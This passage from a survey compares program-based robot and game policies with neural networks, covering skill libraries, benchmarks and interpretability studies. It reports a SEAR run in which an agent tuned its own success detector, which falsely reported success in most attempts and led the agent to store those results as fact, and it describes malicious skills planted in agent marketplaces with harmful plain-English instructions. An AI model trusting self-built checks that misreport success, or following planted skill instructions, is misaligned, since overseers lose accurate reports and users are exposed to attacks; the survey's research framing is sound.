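ASPIRE's best results are far higher than CaP-Agent0's. With Claude Opus 5.5, it averages 99% over 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks. But ASPIRE uses a newer model, and its agents practise each task on 15 layouts before the test. Its detailed log also matters. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, success rose from 14% to 62% when Lu and colleagues added the system that records and reruns programs, although Li and colleagues read the experiment as adding the skill library at the same time.

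In these LIBERO-PRO tests, ASPIRE runs one finished program per task on 50 new layouts without changing it. The model and the library are used only beforehand, so Lu and colleagues tested a program that an inspector can read in full. *HarnessPAI* (2026) also uses a program that stays fixed during each run, and reaches 96.5% on LIBERO-PRO. But its program relies on a learned action model to handle objects, and an inspector can't read that part.

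Lu and colleagues kept the model in the loop for other tasks, including solving a Rubik's Cube with a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra called the robot's tools and wrote down what it learned as it went. On the first attempt, the cube was still unsolved after 51 minutes, but the next two attempts succeeded. The average time per completed turn of the cube fell from 17 minutes to 3. All three attempts took place in one continuous session, so the model could also draw on its memory of earlier attempts, and the written skills may account for only part of the improvement.

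### How libraries go wrong

A library preserves mistakes as well as successes. Li and colleagues describe an example from SEAR, a benchmark where coding agents practise robot tasks. In one run, an agent built its own success detector and tuned it on 16 episodes. The detector later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent stored these results as facts and stopped each attempt when the detector reported success. Its final score was 4.6%, while two other runs with the same set-up reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

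It helps to test skills more strictly before adding them to the library. In RoboBridge, a new version of a skill must beat the old one on fresh layouts. When the developers removed this rule, the success rate fell from 83% to 69% on one part of LIBERO-PRO and from 94% to 63% on another.

Even a sound skill can lower success on tasks it doesn't suit. As ASPIRE's library grew from 50 source tasks to 90, average success rose, but success on one version of a task, turning on the stove and placing the moka pot, fell from 68% to 26%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that entries in their library are never rechecked after being added, and that some may become outdated or misleading. Another system, DynaHarness, widened a routine for putting things into a microwave so that it applied to every appliance and surface. The change passed its test but then led to 79 fewer successes on tasks that involved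 placing an object on a stove.

A function's description can also overstate what its code does. One of CaP-Agent0's nine functions rescales a vector to length 1. Its description says the result always has that length, but the code returns the vector unchanged if its length is almost zero. This is a sensible precaution and will rarely matter, but a model that relies on the description will not account for it.

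Skills also become less reliable when the surroundings change. In SEAR, one frozen program succeeded in 94.4% of new situations but in only 9% after someone moved the camera, because it relied on a particular camera position without checking it.

In the most extreme case Li and colleagues report, an agent revised a library over 123 rounds, proposing 847 changes and accepting 57. One perception skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 separate thresholds. Every line of the library was open to inspection, but few people would read a skill that long. The robot never completed the target task in 486 attempts, so counting accepted changes would have given a false impression of progress.

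### Skills as packages for commercial agents

Software agents now use skills that people write, share and install. A typical skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with the skill's name and a one-line description, which the agent uses to decide whether the skill is relevant. Instructions in ordinary language follow, and the folder may also contain scripts. The instructions are not a program and, as Li and colleagues note, an agent has to interpret them before anything runs, so someone who reads them can't be sure what the agent will do.

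*SkillsBench* (2026) measured how much such packages help. In a test with three combinations of model and agent software, skills prepared by people raised success by 18 to 25 percentage points. Skills the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 8 to 12 points compared with no skills. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, reports a smaller average loss from self-written skills, 1.3 points. It also reports that focused guidance of moderate length helped, while exhaustive documentation made results slightly worse.

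Self-written skills do better if something tests and revises them. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) compared several sources of skills:

| Skills available to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model in advance | 42.9% |
| Prepared by people | 56.4% |
| Optimized automatically by Skill∞ | 60.7% |

In these tests, the agent already had suitable skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents that had to find skills in a collection of 34,000. Success dropped even when the collection included the right skills, and when it didn't, success was close to that of agents with no skills. An agent searching for a skill has little more than a one-line description to go on, so a vague or overstated description can easily lead it to the wrong one.

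Skills written by strangers add a security problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes authors who deliberately publish harmful skills, attackers who take over a harmless skill, and developers who are careless. A skill can contain harmful instructions in plain English, which a scanner that checks only code will miss. The study drew on 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, and 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability, according to the summary in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). That figure includes careless mistakes, so it does not mean that a quarter of skills are attacks.

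Deliberate attacks happen on a large scale. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 count by Cisco of more than 800 malicious skills that one campaign had planted in the ClawHub registry, roughly 20% of everything there. Automatic scanners are not yet dependable. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that they flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The marketplaces use different scanners, and many of the warnings may be false alarms.

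### What an inspector gets

An inspector can read the skills in the library, a log of what has happened so far, and each snippet before it runs. But the rule that chooses the next snippet is in the language model's weights.

One of Fu and colleagues' cube re-stacking trials shows the difference between understanding an agent's code and predicting what it will write next. The model's first snippet requested a grip for each cube and used whatever was returned. For the red cube, this was a point close to the robot's own base and far from the cube. After reading the log, the model wrote a second snippet that used the cube's estimated position instead if the grip was within 20 cm of the base. Both snippets are easy to follow, but someone who had read only the first snippet and the log could not have predicted the second, because the model could just as well have requested another grip or moved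 the arm to get a better view.

The decision to stop is equally hard to predict. After each attempt, CaP-Agent0 replies with either new code or the word "FINISH". Its prompt includes an instruction to stop when the task is complete, but no code defines what the agent will treat as complete.

A log like ASPIRE's is better for working out what went wrong than for predicting what comes next. In the radio task, anyone could use it to trace the failure to a particular navigation call and its target position. A video of a VLA-controlled robot hesitating in front of the same table would not show whether the cause was perception or planning.

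Being able to read each snippet is only useful if someone reads it. In the CaP-X timing tests, Gemini 3 Pro took between 7 and 24 seconds on average to write code for a trial. CaP-Agent0's program for stacking two cubes and a tennis ball is nearly 170 lines long, and a careful reader would need much longer than 24 seconds to check it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* notes that users of commercial agents tend to install whole skills without reviewing what they can do, and that people grow tired of approving requests while an agent runs.

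A fixed check on every command avoids this fatigue and does not require predicting what the model will do. Li and colleagues describe 110 simulated trials in which a drone system received commands to fly the aircraft out of a permitted area. The language model declined 48 of the commands, the server that passes commands to the drone blocked the other 62, and no aircraft left the area.

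## Measuring performance against neural policies

Readable policies would be of little use if they performed far worse than networks. The 2018 racing programs were an early test, and the result looked good for programs. Verma and colleagues trained a network on each of two tracks, found a program that imitated it, and raced both on two other tracks not used in training. Lap times are in minutes and seconds.

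| Training track | Race track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | same | 0:54.3 | 1:01.6 |
| Easier | CG Track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.6 |
| Easier | E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.6 |
| Harder (Aalborg) | same | 1:49.7 | 2:38.9 |
| Harder (Aalborg) | Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.7 |
| Harder (Aalborg) | Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.8 |

The programs took 13% longer per lap than the network on the easier training track and 45% longer on the harder one. They always finished on the four new tracks, where the network crashed every time.

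The programs also performed better with faulty sensors. Verma and colleagues blocked the readings for engine speed and track position with 50% probability. On the easier track, the network crashed after 21 metres, while the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing. This is surprising, because the programs depend on exactly those two sensors and the network had 27 others.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

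The network and the program differed in more than their form. The network received 29 sensors, and the program used two of them. The network also drove much faster, so it reached unfamiliar bends at a higher speed. Either difference could have caused the crashes. To find out whether the form itself matters, researchers have to keep everything else the same:

1. Both policies get the same inputs. Memory counts as an input, since a policy that can store what it saw ten steps ago has more to go on than one that sees only the present.
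2. Both pursue the same reward, and that reward covers what the test measures. A reward for speed on one track gives a network no reason to learn to brake for the sharper bends of another.
3. Each method gets enough runs with different random seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes a computer's random choices, such as a network's starting weights.)
4. The researchers freeze the program before the test, and they count any neural network it calls as part of the policy.
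5. The test situations play no part in development, and that includes the choice of which version to keep.

Racing results vary a lot with the random seed. Verma and colleagues noted in their 2019 follow-up that the simulator can give different results even with the same seed. The 2018 tables contain only one result per method and track.

### Giving networks the same advantages

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues re-examined three tasks on which programs had seemed to do better than neural networks in out-of-distribution (OOD) situations, meaning those unlike anything met in training. They still used neural networks but changed how they trained them. They presented a first version in 2025 and the full paper at ICML in 2026.

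For racing, the researchers halved one of the weights in the reward, which adds points for speed along the track and subtracts points for straying from the centre line. This led the networks to drive more slowly. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track with the changed reward, 13 learned to complete a lap. Of those 13, 76% also finished the first new track and 69% the second. On Aalborg only four of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four finished both new tracks. With the original reward, none of the three networks they trained could finish a new track, while the programs from all three runs of the 2018 method could.

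So a cautious network can do what the 2018 programs did, but like them it drives slower laps. Training also fails more often than it succeeds, though an engineer can discard the failures using the training track alone. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs were safe because the search was bad at finding fast ones. If it had found programs that exploited the training track as well as the network did, those might have crashed too.

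In Karel, Trivedi and colleagues compared their programs, which perceive only the cells around the robot, with a network that saw the entire grid. Rajabpour and colleagues instead gave a small, simple network the programs' narrow view plus the robot's last action, and trained it on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells. On grids of 100 by 100, it solved four of the five tasks and did better overall than Trivedi and colleagues' programs. A network that sees a whole small grid can come to rely on details that are different in a large one. Seeing only the neighbouring cells pushes a network toward rules that work at any size, such as following the right-hand wall in a maze.

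The third task was getting a car out from between two parked cars, for which Inala and colleagues had found their small state machine. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units long in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Neural policies succeeded in 86% of attempts with the training gaps but only 18% with the tighter ones, while state machines succeeded in 26% and 16%. Six of the 15 networks handled all 100 training situations, but none of them handled all 100 tighter ones. Only two of the 30 state machines handled all the training situations, but both also handled all the tighter ones. Keeping only policies with a perfect training record would therefore have yielded reliable state machines but unreliable networks.

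These figures are from the 2025 version. The 2026 paper concludes that networks trained with such changes can generalize as well as the programs, or better, across the three benchmarks.

Rajabpour and colleagues also looked for a task that should favour programs, and chose the maze with wide corridors, which breadth-first search solves with its queue. The evolved Python program scored a perfect 1.00 on grids of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100. A network with a built-in memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11 over 30 seeds. The gap is large, but the comparison breaks two of the rules above, because the program comes from a single run and starts with the full map. A fair test would make it build its own map as it explored. A program would probably still score higher, since keeping a list of visited cells takes one line of Python.

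A small language expresses a policy as readable rules and also limits what the policy can respond to. The re-test separates these two effects. Much of the advantage on new tracks and larger grids came from the limits, which a network can have too. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* proposes two conditions for success in new situations: the space of possible policies has to contain one that generalizes, and the search has to be able to find it. In racing and Karel, both kinds of policy met the first condition, but the networks needed a different reward or narrower inputs to meet the second. In the parking task, the language clearly contains a good state machine, but 28 of 30 searches failed to find one.

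### Programs written from the source code

Coding agents have changed the second condition, because they can reason about a task before trying anything. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of 16 simulated tasks. The code specifies how each action changes the situation and what earns a reward. The tasks were StarCraft battles between small teams, cooperation exercises for simple moving agents, grid-world puzzles, and landing or walking in a two-dimensional physics simulator.

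For each task, Codex could play up to 1,600 episodes while it revised its program, and the version with the best score over 100 episodes became the final one. That program ran without the language model and received the same observations as the networks. In StarCraft, each unit chose its own actions based on what it could see. Zhang and colleagues repeated the process three times and tested frozen versions on new seeds without showing Codex the results.

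They also ran the experiment without the source code, giving Codex only a description of the task and its inputs and outputs. The table shows some of the averages next to those of a standard reinforcement learning method for each task.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Program, no source code | Program, with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 (wins) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
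| StarCraft, 8 units against 9 (wins) | 95% | 79% | 85% |
| StarCraft, corridor (wins) | 0% | 94% | 99% |
| DoorKey, a grid puzzle (successes) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lunar lander with wind (reward) | 148 | 281 | 278 |
| Two-legged walker (reward) | 209 | 236 | 296 |
| Two-legged walker, obstacle course (reward) | −96 | −28 | −13 |

With the source code, the programs beat the standard method for the task on 15 of the 16 tasks, but some of those methods were weak baselines. DQN, the standard method for the grid puzzles, picks an action from the current view, while the programs could also store earlier views, so the two had equal inputs only at each single step. Zhang and colleagues also tested stronger methods, which learn a neural model of the environment and use it to plan or practise. These beat the programs on four tasks, including both walking tasks. The programs' scores in the table are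 also slightly inflated because they come from the same 100-episode checks used to choose which version to keep.

The programs took far fewer steps of play to develop than the neural policies. To reach an 80% success rate on DoorKey, Codex used 1,789 steps, while the fastest neural method used 400,000. In the StarCraft battle of three against five, Codex used about 19,000 steps, compared with 1.6 million. The difference was much smaller on the basic walking task, at 530,000 steps compared with 633,000. These counts leave out the cost of running GPT-6 Astra, which Zhang and colleagues agree should be part of the comparison.

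Access to the source code raised the average score on only eight tasks, made no difference on five and lowered it on three. Codex could still experiment without the code, and it may have learned a lot about these well-known public benchmarks in training.

When Codex could not experiment, the source code made a much larger difference. In one simulated kitchen task, it had only recordings of a robot arm doing four jobs, few of them complete successes. Its programs finished all four jobs in 92% of episodes when Codex had the source code and in 3% when it did not. The rewards in the recordings show that a job has been completed, but not which one. The source code contains the completion rule for each object, so Codex could sort the recordings by job.

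The programs also depended less on the small rewards for partial progress that reinforcement learning usually relies on. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only final success, the standard StarCraft method fell to zero wins on all four maps. The programs still won every battle on three of the maps, and 56% on the fourth, where eight units faced nine. Codex could read what counted as winning, so it did not have to win by chance first.

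### When the task changes under a frozen program

The programs in the same study were brittle. One program for avoiding moving obstacles on an 8 by 8 grid succeeded every time there, but only 84% of the time on a 16 by 16 grid and 15% on a 6 by 6 grid with random layouts. Changing the size of the robot's field of view cut the success rate of most of the grid programs to nearly zero, largely because they expected inputs in a different format.

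Codex revised the programs once, working from the source code without any practice, and success on the altered grid puzzles rose to between 99% and 100%. The StarCraft programs were harder to adapt. A revised program won 94% of battles with ten units against eleven, 14% with five against six, and none with 27 against 30. When the units could see farther than before, the original program for eight against nine won 98% of battles, while the revised one won 71%.

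A frozen program may therefore fail in new situations, as the racing re-test suggests, but the coding agent can write a new one with little effort. A revised program is a different policy, so a comparison should list its score separately, as Zhang and colleagues' tables do.

### Household robots that follow spatial instructions

Unlike the policies in the grid puzzles and StarCraft battles, a robot's policy has to locate objects from camera images. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, compared programs with VLAs on 14 simulated household tasks, such as reaching for the second tool from the left or putting a bowl in the right part of a cabinet. The 469 test episodes had new layouts and reversed the spatial relation from training, so a robot trained to take the left-hand object might have to take the right-hand one.

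The VLA learned from about 2.5 million frames of demonstrations. To write the programs, a language model had ten practice episodes per task, with feedback on the outcome of each. One more episode served as a check before the researchers froze the program. Strict success means finishing the task. Soft success also counts episodes in which the robot made no decisive contact but was clearly heading for the right target.

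| Policy | Strict success | Soft success |
|---|---|---|
| VLA | 27.9% | 41.6% |
| VLA, with the target marked by a vision-language model | 34.1% | 48.8% |
| VLA, with the true target marked | 44.8% | 60.3% |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 47.3% | 61.2% |
| Programs by Gemini 3 | 33.3% | 50.3% |
| Programs by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 5.3% | 39.0% |

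Claude Fable 5.1's programs had a strict success rate at least as high as the plain VLA's on all 14 tasks. The largest gap was in reaching for dice, where the programs succeeded 94% of the time and the VLA 19%. On the pizza plate task, the rates were almost equal, at 22% for the programs and 20% for the VLA.

The programs had much more to work with than the VLA, however. They had depth images, from which they could calculate the position of anything in view, and ready-made functions for driving and for moving the arm. They could also query GPT-5 and use another neural network, Molmo2, to point at objects. The VLA got ordinary camera images and the state of the robot's joints, and it had to produce all the movements itself. The simulator also paused while a program was computing, but kept running while the VLA worked out its next movements.

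Chen and colleagues measured the effect of one of these differences by marking the correct object with a dot. This raised the VLA's strict success from 28% to 45%, close to the level of GPT-6 Astra's programs. Much of the VLA's difficulty was therefore in choosing the right object. The simulator supplied the dot, which a real robot would not have, but a dot placed by a small vision-language model still gave about a third of the improvement.

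The comparison also tests less of the code than it may seem to, because a program can pass the whole instruction to Molmo2 and reach for whatever it points at. A neural network then identifies which tool is second from the left. The quality of the code still clearly matters, since all five language models had the same functions and perception tools, and their programs' strict success ranged from 5% to 51%. Together with the LIBERO-PRO scores, the comparison is decent evidence that programs built on strong perception can follow changed instructions better than current VLAs, but weak evidence about programs apart from their perception tools.

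### Competing with programs that people wrote

For many years, students at Tsinghua University have competed by writing programs that play newly invented games. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) turns 12 of these games and 1,920 past entries into a benchmark called AAArena, which compares coding agents with human programmers. It includes no neural policies, but it helps show the standard of program that a neural policy would have to beat.

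A coding agent gets the rules and a simple starting program. It can arrange 128 matches against opponents of its choice, study the replays, and request 16 rankings against all entries for that game. Its result is its best rank. Yang and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent software, with three runs per game, and reported the median.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six of the 12 games. None of the seven combinations came first in any of the other six, although the best ranks there included a second place and three fifth or sixth places. The agents tended to do worse in games with long rules. At least one combination came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. (The length of the rules is a poor measure of a game's difficulty in general, since Go has fewer rules than any game in the set.)

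More practice did not help much. Yang and colleagues tripled the practice allowance for one model, GLM-5.3, in four games that it had failed to win. Its best rank stayed the same in two games and rose from 26th to 19th and from 9th to 6th in the other two. In the game where it had ranked 26th, the model improved more, to 15th, when it studied replays of other players' matches instead of its own.

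In one successful run of Dorado, a game about mining gold and training heroes, GLM-5.3 first corrected how its program assigned miners, which took it to 14th place. It then concentrated upgrades on two heroes and rose to third, and a rule for cautious counterattacks brought it to second. Other ideas, such as a team of four heroes, sent it back below 40th place, and the agent restored its best version each time.

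These ranks do not meet the fifth condition for a fair comparison, because the agent develops its program against the same opponents that decide its final rank, and its best result from up to 16 rankings counts. The students also improved their programs through matches on a shared ladder, but their archived programs no longer change to counter a new entrant. Opponents that the agent had not played during development would be a harder test.

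### Where programs match, win and lose

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with recorded data show the clearest division by type of task. Neither the programs nor the neural methods could practise. Codex and the neural methods both had the recordings, but only Codex had the source code. The scores below are averages on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100.

| Tasks | Best neural method | Programs |
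|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through a maze | 62 | 177 |
| Kitchen jobs with a robot arm | 54 | 90 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 63 | 72 |
| Running, hopping and walking | 81 | 60 |
| Using a robot hand with many joints | 35 | 17 |

Programs outperform neural policies when the solution is a procedure that someone could describe, even a long one, with steps such as remembering where the key was, opening the door or braking before the goal. The grid puzzles, the ball in the maze and most of the StarCraft battles have solutions like this. In StarCraft, for example, the programs make long-range units retreat from approaching enemies between shots and have the other units attack one target together.

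In many other tasks, programs and networks now perform similarly, and which comes out ahead depends on the details of the comparison. This is true of the racing and Karel results, and of the Atari games, where Codex's programs had a slightly lower median score than PPO. It is probably true of household robots too, at least until someone compares a VLA and a program that have the same perception.

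Programs still perform worse than neural policies when a task requires fine, continuous coordination of many joints. On recorded running and hopping data, they came close to the neural methods when much of the data came from an expert policy. When the data came from a policy that was still learning, they fell far behind, scoring 26 against 95 on one hopping task. The earlier walking programs that matched deep reinforcement learning used a physics simulator to look ahead at every step.

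Some of the good scores in control tasks also come from programs that are hard to interpret. With only 1% of the recordings for the half-cheetah, Codex produced a policy that scored 41, as good as any neural method with the same data. The policy uses kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that predicts each movement from the similarity between the current state and thousands of recorded ones. The code is short and clear, but the behaviour depends on numbers fitted to the recordings, so reading the code gives little idea of how the robot will move.

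## Reading the program: can a person predict it?

Researchers have to test a program on readers to find out whether it is readable, but for a long time they didn't. Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they could not easily show the interpretability of their programs by experiment, and they printed examples instead. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) describe it as common practice to present a few programs and claim that they are interpretable. They suspect that proper studies were missing because recruiting programmers takes time and money. They also point out that a neural network counts as a program if the language has statements for adding layers and nodes, so being a program is not enough to make a policy interpretable.

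### Working out one action, or knowing the whole policy

The standard test of simulatability is to give people the policy and a situation and ask what the policy will do. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) follow the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton in separating two abilities this can involve, the ability to carry out the computation for one situation and the ability to read through the entire policy.

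One of their own examples shows the difference. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to get up the right-hand slope. With names added for the two inputs, the policy looks like this:

```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.63
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
# take the action with the largest value
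```

Suppose the car is near the bottom, at position −0.5, and moving right at 0.01. The three values are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, the values are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and it pushes left. The policy seems to push whichever way the car is already going, which is a sensible way to build up a swing.

Someone who stopped there would wrongly predict what the car does at position 0.2, moving right at 0.05. The values are −0.77, 0.46 and 0.31, and the car coasts. It is already fast enough to reach the top. Calculating each action takes a minute with a calculator, but finding every situation in which the car coasts takes some algebra.

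Policies can also rank differently on the two abilities. VIPER's half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, but if it were balanced, you would need only 12 or 13 tests to work out any one action. A tiny network with four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs has 30 weights and constants. You need all 30 for every action, but you can see them all at once. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than formulas and networks, but they agree with Lipton that a compact network can be easier to take in than a very deep tree.

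### What the human studies measured

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested whether 50 people could predict the actions of a decision tree. The tree imitates a network trained with PPO to play the Atari maze game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw the tree and four game situations, and had to work out which of nine actions the tree would choose in each. The researchers recorded their answers and how long they took, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. An earlier version of the study, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), gave the same task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning.

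One question listed these values: feature 2 is 6,187.5, feature 4 is 765.0 and feature 12 is 6,892.5. In the tree from the earlier version, the relevant path goes like this:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.3? Yes, so go left.
2. Is feature 4 at most 2,304.7? Yes, so go left.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,694.6? Yes, so the tree chooses action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can get this right. But the features are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody has worked out what they stand for. A participant with a perfect score still couldn't predict what the tree will do when a ghost approaches. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also had a language model put the tree's decisions into words, and its explanation for one was that feature 13 had exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 had stayed below theirs.

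The same study contains a tree for LunarLander that people can understand much better. Its inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. In Qian and colleagues' example, the tree checks whether the craft is descending, whether it is rotating to one side, and whether its descent speed exceeds a stricter limit, then fires the main engine. This path also has three tests, and a person could come close to predicting it from watching the lander. The human study used only Ms. Pac-Man, so it did not test this.

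This study has other limitations. The question above fits the tree from 2025, but the 2026 paper cites a different tree for its questions, and that tree starts with feature 13, for which the questions give no value. The paper also prints only the top three levels of its trees, while the reported game scores come from the full trees. The 50 participants gave 200 answers in total, but these covered only four situations and one tree, with no second policy for comparison. Trust is also a poor substitute for prediction, since people can trust a policy they have misunderstood.

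A high score on a prediction test can also mean little if the policy almost always takes the same action. One of the networks that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded situations. The decision tree that imitates it has no conditions, so anyone could predict it perfectly. It therefore matters how well people would do without seeing the policy, for instance by always naming its most common action.

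When a tree only explains a network that still chooses the actions, a person who reads the tree perfectly may still mispredict the agent. On LunarLander, one tree agreed with its network in 78% of situations, so a person who followed the tree exactly would mispredict the network about one time in five. In the 2025 version, a tree for the racing game RoadRunner agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time, although the tree earned a higher score. That tree could work well as a policy, but it would mislead someone using it to predict the network.

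### Three people repair a Karel program

In a test closer to what an engineer does, Trivedi and colleagues asked people to improve three mediocre Karel programs that the team's search had found. The participants could program but had never seen Karel's language or the tasks. They had 30 minutes per program and could change at most five statements in one attempt and at most three in another. The table gives average rewards, where 1 is the maximum.

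| Task | Original program | Three edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff (add a marker wherever there already is one) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner (put a marker in each corner) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester (collect every marker) | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report average gains of 97% with three edits and 125% with five. Much of that comes from FourCorner, where the program started so low that its gains were 200% and 268%. Only three people took part, but every average rose, and nobody could get similar gains from a neural policy by changing three of its weights.

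The original FourCorner program is mostly a long run of right turns, which only spin the robot on the spot, followed by a single marker. One participant left the turns alone and added three statements near the end, so that the robot moves forward nine cells, puts down a marker and turns right, and does this four times. The edited program earned the full reward. The participant had to understand the task and the language but hardly needed to understand the original program, since most of it does nothing useful. The new loop works only on grids of the same size, because it always moves the robot nine cells instead of checking for a wall.

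Participants could also run the program as often as they liked and see a replay of the robot and the current reward. So the experiment is good evidence that people can repair small programs by trial and error, but weaker evidence that they can predict what a program will do from its text alone.

### Language models and file sizes in place of people

Since human studies are slow, researchers have looked for measurements that a computer can make. Bashir and colleagues use a language model as the reader. Their score is called LINT, and they compute it as follows:

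1. One copy of the model, the *explainer*, receives the program and a description of its language. It writes an explanation in ordinary words, without going line by line and without programming jargon.
2. Another copy, the *verifier*, checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
3. A third copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the explanation and the description of the language, and tries to write the program again. It gets five attempts.
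4. The computer runs the original and the five new versions and keeps the best match.

For a set of n programs, the score is

LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′),

where π is the original, π′ is the best reconstruction, and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. B can be the share of situations in which both choose the same action. If the reconstruction agrees with the original in 90 out of 100 situations, B is 0.9. The ban on line-by-line explanation is essential. Without it, the explainer could dictate a neural network weight by weight, and the network would come out as perfectly interpretable.

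To test the score, Bashir and colleagues needed programs whose readability they already knew. They compared ten ordinary C programs, for jobs like computing factorials or sorting, with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code that do the same jobs. They also took 30 policies for MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game, and made them harder to read by adding lines that have no effect. Search had found 20 of these policies, and people had written the other ten. They used GPT-4 for all three roles. More obscure code received lower scores, and the correlation was strong.

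That is reassuring, but it only shows that LINT detects these particular kinds of damage. Useless lines do occur naturally, as in the FourCorner program. But a program full of unexplained constants could still score well, because the instructions allow the explainer to include numbers in the description. The score also depends on how B is defined. In MicroRTS, most actions are workers fetching resources, so two quite different strategies can produce the same actions most of the time. Bashir and colleagues therefore also compare who wins each match and which units the two programs build.

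They still regard user studies as the gold standard. A language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner who is trying to learn from the program, or less about an unusual programming language than the engineers who use it every day. They also warn against letting a search optimize for LINT, since the search might find ways around the rules for explanations. Their results come from GPT-4. Today's models can follow much more convoluted code, which probably makes them worse stand-ins for an ordinary reader.

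Kohler and colleagues use computer measurements instead of human readers. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of working out one action by hand, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. These measurements mean little unless all policies are in the same form, because a program can call a policy with a single line, `policy.predict(state)`, whether the policy contains ten numbers or ten million. They therefore *unfold* every policy into plain Python that spells out each operation, like the MountainCar example. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same measurements regardless of their size. Afterwards, the measurements agreed with earlier user studies.

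They applied this to about 40,000 policies that imitate trained networks: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees with weighted sums in their tests, and small networks. No kind of policy offered the best balance of readability and reward on every task, so knowing that a policy is a tree is not enough to judge that balance. Small networks tended to get the most reward on simple control problems, while trees tended to do best on Atari games when the inputs were the positions of objects, though only about 400 of the policies were for Atari. Some of the more readable policies got more reward than less readable ones.

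These proxies are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but they ignore meaning. The tree with the unnamed Ms. Pac-Man features and the top of the lunar lander's tree would score similarly. The proxies are also of little use for a language like Karel, which has loops, because none of the four kinds of policy has them.

### Why short programs can still be hard to read

Even when all the inputs have names, constants can make a program difficult to predict. *Scheduling That Speaks* prints a policy of only two conditions that chooses among three rules of thumb for a factory:

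```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining
elif -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    fewest operations remaining
else:
    shortest processing time
```

The five inputs describe the state of the factory. AM, for example, is the share of machines that are free, and ST describes how evenly the shortest remaining operation times are balanced. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the policy favours the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the policy favours the job with the fewest operations left. The switch comes at about 0.63, but no planner would see that by looking at the formula, and it moves whenever one of the other four inputs changes. The only reason a planner could be given for ST's weight being −1.84 and not −1.5 is that an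 optimizer found that it worked.

The researchers limited their programs to a depth of four because large ones are hard to understand. If every path has four conditions, that still allows 15 conditions and, with six constants in each, 90 numbers. They also prove what such a limit can cost. Under some assumptions about the task, the best program of depth d falls short of the best possible policy by at most

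(L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × c^d,

where L_V and L_Q measure how abruptly the value of a situation can change, and c is a number below 1 that depends on how evenly the conditions divide up the situations. If c is 0.7, a fifth level lowers this limit by 30% and raises the possible number of conditions from 15 to 31. A few extra levels therefore make a program much longer for a gain that keeps shrinking. The choice of four was the researchers' judgement. No one tested at what depth planners lose track, and a language model, ChatGPT-4.1, wrote the explanation of the printed policy.

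Memory makes a program hard to predict for a different reason, because the reader may not be able to see the stored values. The Breakout program that Weng's coding agent wrote starts to aim off-centre after 1,024 steps without a reward. Someone who has the code and a picture of the screen can't say where the paddle will go, since the picture doesn't show how many steps have passed since the last reward. A fair prediction test has to include the values of such counters, and an operator would need them on a display in daily use.

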